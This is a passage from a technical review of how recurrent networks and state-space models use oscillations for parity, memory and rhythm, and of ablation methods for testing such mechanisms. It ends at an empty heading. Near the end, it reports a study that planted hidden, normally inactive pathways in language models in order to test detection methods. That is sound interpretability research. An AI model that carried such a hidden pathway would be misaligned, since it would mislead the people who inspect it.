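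To test the theory, Grazzi and colleagues extended the range of Mamba's entries from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] by replacing each entry $s$ with $2s - 1$. They made a similar change to DeltaNet, whose matrices are not diagonal. They trained the networks on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256 symbols. The scores below are the best of three runs, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy.

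| Network | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

These results fit the theorems well. Both networks learned parity once they could flip the sign of a state. Only DeltaNet came close to solving modular arithmetic, as expected if that task requires rotations, because products of real diagonal matrices can flip the signs of a state but cannot rotate it.

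The limitation may not show up on short sequences. Khavari and colleagues trained networks to compute parity on sequences of length 8, and Mamba and the Mamba–S4D combination both reached 100% accuracy, while S4D reached 99.7%. On longer sequences, up to length 10,000, an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network stayed at 100%, but all three linear networks fell to 50% because they had not learned to count.

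The eigenvalue theorems do not apply to nonlinear networks, but the argument about cycles does. In *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026), plain recurrent networks trained on sequences of length 16 had perfect accuracy at length 64 on parity and counting modulo 3, in all five runs on each task.

### Architectures that put the rotation back

Designers had removed complex eigenvalues, and the rotations they produce, for efficiency. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe how successive models went from complex matrices to real diagonal ones, and then to a single number multiplying the whole state. Mamba-3 restores the rotations as 2 × 2 blocks whose angles depend on the input, so an input of one can turn the state by 180 degrees while a zero leaves it unchanged. The model solved synthetic arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, whereas Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without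 the rotations did no better than guessing. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) reports a similar result for parity. Its block-diagonal networks could solve the task when their eigenvalues were allowed to be negative.

To save computation, Mamba-3 keeps track of the accumulated rotation and applies it to the vectors that write to the state and read from it, instead of rotating the stored state itself. The result is mathematically the same, but a researcher who recorded only the stored state could miss the rotation. The argument about cycles still holds, because the network also carries the accumulated angle from step to step, so the angle is part of its internal state.

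A network that allows negative eigenvalues will not necessarily learn to use them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes these eigenvalues as important for state tracking in DeltaNet-family networks. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo hybrid, which allows them, performed at chance on problems that involved swapping the values of variables.

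### A cycle made by rounding

The same paper found a gap between the eigenvalue theorems and real computers. Grazzi and colleagues assumed that the network multiplies its matrices exactly and rounds afterwards. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* rounds every product instead, and gives this example:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 0 and 1, so in exact arithmetic any state stops changing after one step. Suppose instead that each product is rounded to two decimal places and the state starts at (0.12, 0.15). The first step gives 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11 and 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. The second gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, which is the starting point. The state therefore alternates forever, and a readout can use it to solve parity on a run of ones.

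The network still oscillates, as the argument about cycles requires, but its eigenvalues don't show it. Even in exact arithmetic, inspecting one matrix at a time can miss a rotation. The paper gives an example of two matrices whose eigenvalues are all 1 but which, applied in alternation, produce a cycle that repeats after six rounds.

The paper also reports training models with 275 million parameters to follow sequences of up to 256 variable assignments, some of which added a number modulo a fixed value. Gated DeltaNet, a variant of DeltaNet, generalised to 64,000 assignments even when its eigenvalues could not be negative. The rounding example may help explain this, since it shows that such a network can count in principle, but there is no evidence that the trained models did it this way.

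### Oscillation as an aid to learning

An oscillation might also be necessary for learning a task, whether or not the finished network uses it. The theory of Park and colleagues, introduced earlier, concerns how long a small change in the state continues to have an effect. They work in continuous time, where the state follows $\dot x = f(x)$ and a small change $\delta$ follows

$$\dot\delta = J(t)\,\delta,$$

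with $J(t)$ the Jacobian of $f$ at the current state. The long-run exponential rate at which $\delta$ grows is its Lyapunov exponent,

$$\Lambda = \limsup_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{\|\delta(t)\|}{\|\delta(0)\|}.$$

The change fades if the exponent is negative and explodes if it is positive. The learning signal that training sends backwards through time fades or explodes in the same way. At a stable fixed point, all the exponents are normally negative.

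On a limit cycle $\phi(t)$, one of them is zero. The velocity along the cycle is $\dot\phi = f(\phi)$, and differentiating this gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\dot\phi = J(t)\,\dot\phi.$$

The velocity obeys the same equation as a small change to the network's state. Because the velocity repeats every cycle, a small change along the direction of travel neither dies out nor grows without bound, which gives one zero exponent. Each additional independent oscillator adds another. A network of $n$ neurons can have up to $n/2$ independent oscillators, and their combined motion can be quasi-periodic. If the oscillators lock together, only one zero exponent remains.

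An oscillation preserves a signal only if its phase is free to shift, as it is in quasi-periodic motion. If a network that updates in steps alternates between two states that attract nearby states, small changes fade as they do at a fixed point, because each of the two is a fixed point of two updates applied together. An alternation that solves parity may therefore not help the network learn over long delays.

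Park and colleagues compare oscillation with two other ways of holding information. A network with two stable fixed points can store one bit indefinitely, but its learning signals fade. A continuous line or ring of resting states preserves both the memory and the learning signals, but almost any small change to the weights destroys it. Stable oscillations (limit cycles) survive such changes. Park and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that periodic and quasi-periodic motion is the only robust kind that preserves learning signals. Even if they are right, a network can do without oscillation. The original LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, has a line of resting states built into each unit, with no adjustable weight that could destroy it.

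Park and colleagues also tested two benchmarks beyond the two difficult ones described earlier, and networks that started with oscillating pairs of neurons learned them faster and better than the others. Training could change all the recurrent weights, so networks with the usual starting weights could have reached the same solutions, but training found them less easily. This is good evidence that the starting weights helped, but weaker evidence that the oscillation itself did, because the rotation blocks also make the weight matrix block-orthogonal, which may be enough to help signals travel. The theory also assumes that the input only weakly disturbs the network's own motion.

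### How far the proofs reach

The argument about cycles applies to networks that carry a fixed-size state from step to step and must work on inputs of every length. Other networks can solve parity differently. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* proves that an idealised transformer, whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length, can count modulo any prime. The transformer uses attention to count the symbols at each position and then computes the remainder. It doesn't need a cycle because it passes no state from one step to the next.

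Within the class it covers, the argument shows that some cycle must exist, but not which of the observed oscillations it is. For example, a parity network might trace a slow spiral in addition to the necessary flip between two states, and the spiral could be incidental even if it accounts for most of the variance in a plot.

The argument does not apply when the correct answer stays the same. FPRM's state nearly reverses at every step while it works on a sudoku, much like the state of a parity network on a run of ones. But the puzzle and its solution do not change, so a constant state could hold the answer. The reversals might still help FPRM find the solution, but testing that requires experiments on the network.

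## Reverse-engineered networks that keep time or hold memories in a rhythm

Even when a task does not force a network to oscillate, researchers can try to work out what the oscillation does in a particular trained network. To reverse-engineer a network, they usually train it, describe how its state changes over time, and build a much smaller model that contains only the suspected mechanism. If the small model can do the same job, the mechanism is sufficient for the task.

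Reproducing a trained network's outputs with a small model does not show that the model's mechanism is necessary. Another mechanism might do the task equally well, and the trained network might not use the one in the model. A small model is more convincing when it also predicts something about the trained network that its builders had not yet looked for.

### A memory stored as a phase

Pals, Macke and Barak (2024), in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, trained networks of 512 units to remember which of two stimuli had appeared and to report it through the timing of a rhythm. Throughout each 0.8-second trial, the network received a reference oscillation of roughly eight cycles per second, which came from recordings of the rat hippocampus. Early in the trial, a short pulse signalled stimulus $a$ or stimulus $b$. From then on the network had to output

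$$\sin(\theta - 0.2\pi)\ \text{after } a, \qquad \sin(\theta - 1.2\pi)\ \text{after } b,$$

where $\theta$ is the phase of the reference. The two targets are identical except that one lags the other by half a cycle, so only the timing reveals which stimulus the network remembers.

To keep the analysis manageable, the researchers restricted the recurrent weights to a matrix of rank two:

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\left(m^{(1)}n^{(1)\top} + m^{(2)}n^{(2)\top}\right).$$

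The recurrent connections can then push the state in only two directions, $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$. After training, the researchers replaced the recorded reference with a pure sine wave, so three numbers fully describe the network: its positions $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ along the two directions, and the sine wave's phase $\theta$.

In the most closely studied networks, the point $(\kappa_1, \kappa_2)$ travels around a loop once per reference cycle. The loops for the two memories cover nearly the same part of the plane, but the state is at a different position on its loop for each memory when the reference reaches a given phase.

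Pals and colleagues then tested whether these loops attract nearby activity. They sampled the network's state once per reference cycle, at the same phase each time. A loop that repeats once per reference cycle returns to the same point at every sample, so it is a fixed point of the map from one sample to the next (a Poincaré map). The eigenvalues of that map's Jacobian determine whether the loop is stable. Both loops were stable, and runs from many starting states quickly settled on one or the other. The memories are therefore phase-locked limit cycles, meaning they keep a fixed timing relative to the reference.

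Because the state stays at a roughly constant distance from the centre of the plane, its angle $\phi$ is almost enough to describe it. This reduces the network to two oscillators, one outside and one inside:

$$\dot\theta = \omega, \qquad \dot\phi = \omega + g(\phi,\theta).$$

The researchers calculated the coupling function $g$ from the trained weights. When they simulated these two equations, they again found two stable trajectories, close to those of the full network.

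A simpler coupling shows how two oscillators can store one bit. Let $\psi = \phi - \theta$ be the phase difference, and suppose that

$$\dot\psi = -k\sin 2\psi - s\sin\psi,$$

where $k$ is positive and $s$ is the strength of the stimulus. Without a stimulus, $\psi$ settles at either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which side of 90 or 270 degrees it starts. This is bistability. A stimulus with $s$ greater than $2k$ makes 180 degrees unstable, so the phase difference moves to 0 and stays there after the stimulus ends. A stimulus of the same strength but opposite sign moves it to 180 degrees. The trained coupling is more complicated, but it has the same effect. A strong enough stimulus leaves only the matching limit cycle stable, and when the stimulus ends, both are stable again but the state is already on the right one.

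Pals and colleagues built a small model from this description, with three groups of units. One group generates an oscillation and receives no reference input. The other two couple that oscillation to the reference, and each stimulus suppresses one of them, which shifts the coupling towards one phase. They drew random weights with this structure for ten networks of 4,096 units, and all ten followed trajectories similar to those of the trained network. An oscillator with a suitable coupling is therefore sufficient for this kind of memory.

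It is less clear how completely the model describes the trained networks. The researchers also fitted the same kind of statistical description to the trained weights and drew new weights from the fit, but only a small fraction of the resulting networks worked. The trained weights must contain some important structure that the fitted description misses.

### What happens without the reference

*Phase remembers*, an earlier conference abstract by Pals, Macke and Barak (2023), reports that the networks' oscillations persist without oscillatory input, so the rhythm is self-sustained and not just a response to the reference. The memory, however, depends on the reference because it consists of a phase difference. Without a reference, nothing in the equations pulls $\phi$ towards one of two timings. An undisturbed network might keep its old timing for a while, but noise would gradually shift it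 and nothing would correct the error.

Lowering the reference amplitude can also destroy the bistability. In the 2024 analysis, the network kept both limit cycles at a lower amplitude only if the reference frequency was lower too.

### The same task with static memories

According to the abstract, static attractors could also have solved the task. The output has to oscillate, but the network receives a reference oscillation as input and only has to pass it on or flip its sign. Fixed points can store which of the two to do.

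In some of the trained networks, the stimulus changed the units' average activity instead of their timing. A unit whose average is far from zero is on the flat part of its response curve, so it hardly transmits the reference signal. Each memory shuts off a different set of units this way, and the remaining units produce the output with the appropriate sign.

Networks with rank-one recurrent weights show most clearly that the task does not require an internally generated oscillation. Their recurrent dynamics run along a single line, so they cannot generate an oscillation by themselves, yet they learned the task when the readout used the units' firing rates. Pals and colleagues analysed one of these networks and found three stable fixed points. The middle one produced the in-phase output and the outer two produced the opposite phase.

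The training set-up also influenced which solution networks learned. They usually learned the phase code if they had a linear readout and a penalty on nonzero average activity. That penalty discourages the shifts in average activity that the static solution uses. With a readout of firing rates and no penalty, they usually learned the static solution, although starting them with weights that produced oscillations made the phase code more likely.

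A network that has learned the phase code probably needs its oscillation while it runs, even though other networks can do the task without an internal rhythm. Pals and colleagues did not report silencing the oscillation, but their equations suggest that doing so would erase the memory. The part of the activity that comes directly from the reference is the same for both memories, and the two loops have nearly the same centre. If an experimenter held $(\kappa_1, \kappa_2)$ at that centre, the output would therefore be almost the same after either stimulus.

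### Networks that have to produce a rhythm

An oscillation is even less surprising in a network that has to generate a rhythmic output without a rhythmic input. In *Dynamical mechanisms of how an RNN keeps a beat* (2024), Zemlianova, Bose and Rinzel trained a network of 500 units to continue a beat. The network received regular pulses for one second, at two to eight per second, along with a constant input that indicated the tempo throughout. It had to output a sine wave that peaked on the beat for at least two seconds. After the pulses stopped, only a changing internal state could produce a changing output, so the network had to oscillate, and the open question was how it did so.

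The researchers sorted the units by type and by when their activity peaked. They found that 344 excitatory and 72 inhibitory units peaked near the beat, while 56 excitatory and 28 inhibitory units peaked between beats. Silencing the 56 excitatory units changed the range of frequencies but did not stop the oscillation. Silencing any other group either stopped it or left too narrow a range of frequencies. Group size doesn't explain the difference, since the network needed the group of 28 but not the group of 56. However, silencing a group removes its average activity along with its rhythm, so the experiment does not show which of the two the network needed. Silencing whole groups is also less precise than silencing individually identified neurons, as researchers have done in networks that imitate hidden Markov models (systems that switch randomly between unobserved states).

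Zemlianova and colleagues then built a model with three variables, each representing the average activity of one group the network needed. They took most of the connection weights from the trained network but adjusted three parameters by hand, partly to slow the inhibitory units' response between beats. The model predicted that as the constant input increased, the oscillation would first appear with a very long period and a large amplitude, just as a stable resting state disappeared. At high input, the oscillation would shrink and speed up until the state spiraled into a new resting point.

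The full network showed both transitions. The first occurred at an input of about 0.18, compared with 0.19 in the model, and the second at about 0.95, compared with 1.57. The model's second threshold is much too high, but matching the type of transition is better evidence for the mechanism than producing similar-looking output would be. The model can also oscillate without the inhibitory group between beats, at least under some conditions, so the trained network may need that group to cover the full range of tempos rather than to oscillate at all.

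### Stopping the rhythm of some units but keeping their average

Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, also required a rhythmic output. They trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms named after brain rhythms: theta (4 to 7 cycles per second, or Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz), beta (14 to 29 Hz) and gamma (30 to 50 Hz). A pulse lasting a tenth of a second selected the frequency band. The input then stayed at zero for more than four seconds, while the average activity of all the units had to keep oscillating in that band. Training also set each unit's own time constant, which determines how quickly the unit responds.

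Yamaguti and Nakamura silenced units either by setting their output to zero (zeroing) or by holding it at its average for the current rhythm (freezing). Freezing resembles the intervention that distinguished the clock from the averager in the earlier example, because it removes a unit's oscillation but keeps its average output.

Freezing the fastest 10% of units reduced beta and gamma power to almost zero in the median network. Freezing the slowest 10% left 96% of the gamma power and 79% of the beta power. The two groups were the same size, so this is a good matched control. Theta depended on units of every speed, and freezing any 10% of units, even a random selection, abolished or strongly suppressed it.

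Zeroing the slow units, by contrast, severely disrupted beta and gamma. These fast rhythms mainly need the slow units' steady activity, which helps set the frequency, but zeroing alone could have wrongly suggested that they need the slow units to oscillate. In one network the researchers examined in detail, the average activity during beta lay near an unstable fixed point whose only growing oscillatory mode had a frequency of 27.7 Hz. During gamma, it lay near a different one, where the frequency was 34.4 Hz.

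Yamaguti and Nakamura froze the units from the beginning of each rhythm, so the fast units may have been necessary for starting it, maintaining it, or both.

Some of their networks also contained large oscillations that barely appeared in the output. When switching from alpha to beta, seven networks suppressed the alpha oscillation in individual units. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating in the alpha band, but their phases shifted so that the oscillations cancelled when averaged. In one of these 13, the units' alpha amplitude roughly doubled on average during beta, while alpha almost vanished from the output. The task does not require this leftover alpha oscillation, since seven networks suppressed it, but it could still influence the units that generate beta in the networks that have it.

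### Remembering a frequency as an amplitude

An internal oscillation is more surprising when the network only has to give a single answer. Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 256 units to compare the frequencies of two noisy sine waves separated by a silent delay. During the delay, the network's state circled with a slowly growing amplitude. By the end, the amplitude reflected the first wave's frequency and was smaller for higher frequencies. The second wave then pushed the state in one of two directions, depending on that amplitude.

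If the delay lasted long enough, every trajectory reached the same limit cycle and the network lost its memory of the frequency. The memory therefore depended on the slow approach to the cycle, which took about a dozen times as long as the time from the start of a trial to the end of the delay. In the networks that Pals and colleagues studied, by contrast, the memories were themselves limit cycles.

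The rhythmic input does not fully explain the oscillation, because a similar amplitude code appeared when networks compared the slopes of two steadily changing signals. But when the frequency could take only five values, the networks stored it in separate fixed points instead. Ichikawa and Kaneko point out that a continuous line of fixed points could in principle store a continuous value too, though training did not produce one.

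The researchers tested the memory by randomly perturbing the network's state during the delay. Networks trained with noise resisted noise better. Their perturbed trajectories ended up no closer to the original ones, but the deviations were confined to fewer dimensions. The researchers attributed the better resistance to the remaining deviations lying mostly along the direction of travel, where they change the phase but not the amplitude.

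This suggests a test that they did not report: stopping the rotation at different times in the delay while preserving the amplitude. Stopping it late might do little harm, because the network has to give the right answer whatever the phase of the first signal, and different phases led to different points at the same amplitude. Stopping it early would be riskier, because the amplitude did not yet vary consistently with the frequency at the start of the delay.

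### Recognising a pattern by shifting a phase

In *Recurrent networks recognize patterns with low-dimensional oscillations*, Murray (2023) trained a network on a simplified version of the card game SET. The network saw three colours in succession, each green, purple or red, and had to output +1 if they were all the same or all different, and −1 otherwise. Training scored only the last 50 milliseconds of each half-second trial, so the task did not require a rhythm, but the network's state still went round a loop about twice per trial, and its output oscillated with it.

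Murray interprets purple as moving the state 120 degrees forward along the loop, red as moving it 120 degrees back, and green as having little effect. Three purples add up to 360 degrees and one card of each colour adds up to zero, so both end at the phase for a valid set. Two purples and a green add up to 240 degrees, which is equivalent to 120 degrees back. The network is in effect adding the colours modulo 3. The proofs about counting do not apply to it, because they concern inputs of every length and this network only received inputs of three cards.

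The trained network ended at the predicted phases. To check the interpretation further, Murray wrote down a single sine wave,

$$f(t) = 7\sin\left(\frac{2\pi t}{0.29} + \Phi(t)\right) - 1.5,$$

where $t$ is in seconds and $\Phi(t)$ is the sum of the phase shifts so far. The formula roughly reproduced one projection of the network's activity. This is a weaker demonstration of sufficiency than the small model of Pals and colleagues, because Murray fitted the curve's amplitude, period and offset by hand and assumed the effect of each colour. The colours were also the only phase perturbations, and Murray did not silence any units.

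Murray had expected the colours to move the network's state between fixed points, and considers it unclear why the network oscillated instead. Three fixed points could store the same sum, with each colour moving the state from one to another. But the trained network probably does depend on its rotation. Its output keeps changing sign during the trial, so the state must reach the right phase at the right time, and freezing it partway through would often give the wrong answer.

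### When the rhythm is in the input

*Rhythmic temporal structure organizes recurrent dynamics to support sequential working memory* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented networks with six stimuli of different orientations, either evenly or irregularly spaced in time. A second sequence followed after a one-second delay, and the output was again a single decision about whether the two sequences matched. The networks could hold information in their activity or in their synapses, whose strength changed temporarily with use.

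Each of 100 networks was trained on both regular and irregular timing. On matching sequences, they were right 99.1% of the time with regular timing and 98.7% with irregular timing. The difference was statistically reliable, but the networks clearly did not need regular input, and an internal rhythm would have only a 0.4-percentage-point advantage to explain.

The more regular the input was, the more closely the networks' activity synchronised with it. A reviewer, in comments eLife published with the preprint, objected that this is nearly true by definition. The measure of regularity and the frequency used to analyse the activity both come from the intervals between stimuli. A network that only responded to each stimulus could also show such a rhythm, as did the single unit with an alternating input described earlier.

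Qin and colleagues also intervened during the delay in 15 networks. Randomly shuffling the synaptic strengths reduced accuracy more than shuffling the units' activity, which suggests that the networks hold the memory more in their synapses than in their activity. This does not test the role of the rhythm. For their revision, they plan to examine whether disrupting the synapses removes the advantage of regular timing, which would be a more relevant test.

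## Silencing neurons and connections

To test whether a trained network needs its oscillation while it runs, researchers can silence neurons, weaken connections or delete directions of the weight matrix. These interventions usually remove more than the oscillation, so the results are hard to interpret.

### Networks that switch at random

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, traced an oscillation to a few neurons and then silenced them. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between a few states an observer cannot see. At each step it emits an output, with probabilities that depend on the current state, then stays in that state or moves to another. The simplest model in the study has two hidden states and three possible outputs. One state emits output 1 on 99% of steps, the other emits output 3 on 99%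 of steps, and both emit output 2 on the remaining 1%. The process has a 5% chance of changing state at each step, so it stays in each state for 20 steps on average.

Torre and colleagues analysed recurrent networks with 150 units that received 100 new random numbers as input at every step. Training compared batches of the networks' output sequences with batches from the Markov model, so the networks had to match the model's statistics rather than reproduce any particular sequence.

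When the researchers switched off the noise, activity from random starting states always settled at a single fixed point, rather than at a separate one for each hidden state as might be expected. With the noise on, the activity travelled in one direction around a closed orbit, slowing in two regions that corresponded to the two common outputs. The orbit grew with the variance of the noise. The oscillation therefore depends on the noise to keep going, and it does not copy a rhythm in the input, because the input has no rhythm.

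Torre and colleagues describe the switching as quasi-periodic, in the loose sense of roughly regular. The Markov model has no rhythm, because its chance of switching is the same at every step. The length of its stays has a standard deviation of 19.5 steps, almost as large as the mean. To imitate it well, a network has to switch at random times rather than at regular intervals, and the orbit is one way to do that.

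### The kick neurons

The state usually stays in one of the slow regions, or clusters, until noise carries it into a "kick-zone". From there it crosses quickly to the other cluster, and the noise hardly affects its path.

Six "kick neurons" start these crossings, three for each direction. While the state is in the cluster that a triplet pushes it out of, the triplet's total input is well below zero, so its neurons are silent. In the kick-zone the input is close to zero, and a little noise can switch them on. They then excite one another and push the state across. Two larger groups, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise. Each group excites one triplet and inhibits the other.

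To test this account, Torre and colleagues either set to zero or doubled the activity of a triplet or the noise that reached it through its larger group. They compared each altered run with an intact run that had the same starting state and the same noise for 60 steps. The comparison is needed because the Markov model itself has a 5% chance of not switching in 60 steps, so a single altered run's failure to switch could be due to chance.

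Both interventions trapped the state in its cluster when the factor was 0 (silencing). When the factor was 2 (doubling), the state crossed but overshot the other cluster. Altering neurons outside the noise-accumulating groups did not stop the switching. The researchers also counted what they call critical eigenvalue pairs, which indicate oscillatory modes at the border of stability. Silencing eliminated these pairs, while doubling did not change their number.

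This is strong evidence that the kick neurons start the crossings. Two different ways of disabling them had the same effect, and the intervention disturbed the network unusually little. A triplet is normally silent in the cluster it leads out of, so setting it to zero there changes nothing until it would have fired.

### An orbit that is also the switching

The experiment's implications for the oscillation are less clear. Torre and colleagues compared the intact networks with the Markov models on four measures: the distance between matched output sequences, the probabilities of going from one output to the next, the frequency of each output, and how often the output changed. They do not report these measures for the silenced networks, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its direction is hardly in doubt, since a state stuck in one cluster would keep producing mostly the same output.

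A bigger problem is that each trip round the orbit takes the network from one cluster to the other and back, and this movement changes the output. Silencing the kick neurons stops both the rotation and the switching, so it can't show whether the network needs to rotate or just needs some way of getting from one cluster to the other. The training history is ambiguous in the same way, because the error's second sharp fall came when the orbit appeared and the network began to switch.

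The doubling experiment comes closer to separating the two, because the oscillatory eigenvalue pairs survived while the trajectory went wrong. Measuring the outputs in this condition would show whether preserving those modes is enough to preserve performance.

A more direct test would silence both triplets and then switch clusters artificially. At each step, with a probability of 5%, the experimenter would replace the state with one recorded earlier in the other cluster. The output could then change at suitable times without any rotation in between. If all four measures returned to normal, the readout would depend on the state being in the right cluster but not on the route that normally takes it there. As a control, the experimenter could replace the state equally often with another from the same cluster. Even after a positive result, the network would still need its kick neurons to switch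 clusters unaided.

Silencing is more informative about an oscillation when the oscillation is not itself the output. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports removing the 50 internal units of a linear recurrent network in order of frequency. The network's task was to distinguish stimuli by their timing. When the fastest-oscillating units were removed first, accuracy stayed high until about 20 were gone. The slow units mattered much more. The fast oscillations therefore look largely incidental in these networks, at least after training.

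### Turning down every connection

A less selective way to stop an oscillation is to weaken all the recurrent connections at once. Ingrosso and Abbott (2018), in *Training dynamically balanced excitatory-inhibitory networks*, trained networks to generate periodic signals without rhythmic input. After training, they multiplied the recurrent weight matrix by a gain $g$. The network rested at a fixed point below a critical gain and oscillated above it.

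Their networks run in continuous time, with a time constant $\tau$ for each unit. Let $\lambda$ be an eigenvalue of the recurrent weights, after multiplying each weight by the slope of the sending unit's response curve at the fixed point. If the fixed point and these slopes stay the same as the gain changes, a small deviation grows or shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{g\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda) - 1}{\tau}.$$

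The oscillation begins when $g = 1/\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)$, and its frequency at that point is

$$f = \frac{\mathrm{Im}(\lambda)}{2\pi\tau\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)}.$$

For example, with $\lambda = 1.25 \pm 0.5i$ and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the network starts to oscillate at about 3.2 cycles per second when the gain reaches 0.8. Ingrosso and Abbott found that a similar formula approximately predicted the frequency. They also consistently found a leading complex pair in networks trained by different methods to produce signals with one dominant frequency.

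This experiment explains how the rhythm arises, but it is weak evidence on whether a network needs one, because these networks had to output a rhythm. On other tasks, lowering the gain would disrupt much more than the oscillation. Suppose the network above also stores a memory along a direction with $\lambda = 1$. At full gain the memory lasts indefinitely, but at a gain of 0.8, which just stops the oscillation, it fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. A drop in accuracy could then come from losing either the oscillation or the memory.

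### Removing directions of the weight matrix

Researchers can remove parts of the weight matrix instead of weakening all of it. Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) did this in networks of 100 units in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*. In one task, the network had to output a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input.

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into components and ranks them by size, meaning how much of the matrix each accounts for. In an example network, the researchers had to keep the 86 largest components to preserve the sine waves, even though the activity occupied fewer than ten dimensions.

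They then ranked directions by their effect on the network's motion. Removing a direction $a$ from the output of the recurrent weights $W$ gives

$$\hat W = W - a(a^{\top}W).$$

For a given state, they compared where the network would go in one time step with $W$ and with $\hat W$. From their equations, the distance between the two destinations is

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\,\left|a^{\top}Wr\right|,$$

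where $r$ is the units' activity and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The distance is greatest when $a$ points along $Wr$, the push that the recurrent connections are giving the state at that moment. Krause and colleagues repeated the calculation at more than 100 states along the network's usual trajectories and combined the results into a single ranked list of "operative dimensions". Keeping 29 of them was enough for the sine waves. When they ranked the directions of activity that the weights respond to, 41 were enough.

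Most of the weight matrix is therefore unnecessary for producing the rhythm. But the ranking depends only on how strongly a direction pushes the state, so a direction that drives a large oscillation would rank highly even if the oscillation had no effect on the output. Operative dimensions can identify the connections that generate an oscillation, but a separate test is needed to show whether the network needs the oscillation to perform the task.

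The effect of a removal can also depend on what else is missing. In a network that had to choose between two answers, keeping the 60 largest components preserved both choices. Adding the 61st made the network give the same answer on both kinds of trial, because it slightly changed the motion at the start of the trial. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) removed selected couplings from networks trained on memory, sine-wave and integration tasks, and found none that was safe to remove in every case.

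### What replaces the silenced activity

Silencing a unit means replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can change the result. The usual options are zero, the unit's average, or a value "resampled" from a run on a different input. Zero is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to think it is neutral for the network. Setting a component to zero also removes its average along with its variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes.

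Replacing a component's output with zeros sometimes has a similar effect to replacing it with an average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports silencing the five attention heads (components that move information between words) that mattered most for school maths problems in a language model. Accuracy fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and 36.3 with averages. Silencing five random heads lowered accuracy by about six points.

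In other experiments, the choice of replacement value greatly affects the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes keeping only the components thought to produce a prediction and replacing all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were resampled values. The result with zeros was inflated because zeroing also removed components that normally oppose the prediction.

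Replacing an oscillating unit's activity with its average stops the rhythm only if the average is taken over whole cycles. If the unit has the same phase in every trial, averaging across trials separately at each time step produces a value that still oscillates. Resampling, which copies the unit's activity from another trial, may change the phase but leave the unit oscillating.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose replacing the choice between these values with a graded scale. They gave language models pairs of statements that differed only in being true or false. If a component's activity is $a$ for one statement and $a'$ for the other, they set it to

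$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a'-a),$$

where $\lambda$ is now the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the activity unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two values, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite statement. Suppose the two values are 3 and 1. Setting the component to zero is then a dose of −2, which goes well past the opposite statement. Ahmad and colleagues recommend several doses within the natural range of −1 to 1. The equivalent for an oscillation would be to shrink its swing around its average in steps, which would show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point.

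### States the network never visits

An experimenter can produce an unnatural state even by combining natural values. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the natural range because it is 1.41 from the origin. Such a state is harmless if the difference does not affect later computation, but it can activate pathways the network does not normally use.

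Tests of oscillations are especially prone to this problem. In the earlier example, holding the state at the centre of the ring was the only intervention that distinguished the clock from the averager. But a state that circles a ring never passes through the middle, so this intervention puts the network in a state it has not been in before. If performance then drops, the cause could be the missing rotation or the unfamiliar state.

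Measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones, the obvious check, can mislead. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on ordinary test prompts but could respond to unnatural states. They then tested how well different detection methods could tell which interventions had changed the model's answer only because of a planted pathway, scoring each method on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance.

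A better method was to keep neurons in later layers within their normal ranges and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This scored 0.82 or more when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models, so that case remains unsolved.

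The problem may be uncommon in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. The share was about 30% for one kind of optimised intervention on a grammar task in the Qwen model. Grant and colleagues suggest penalising unnatural states when training the method that chooses the intervention. Matched controls also help, and later experiments on looped models use energy-matched ones.

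### When other parts make up for the loss

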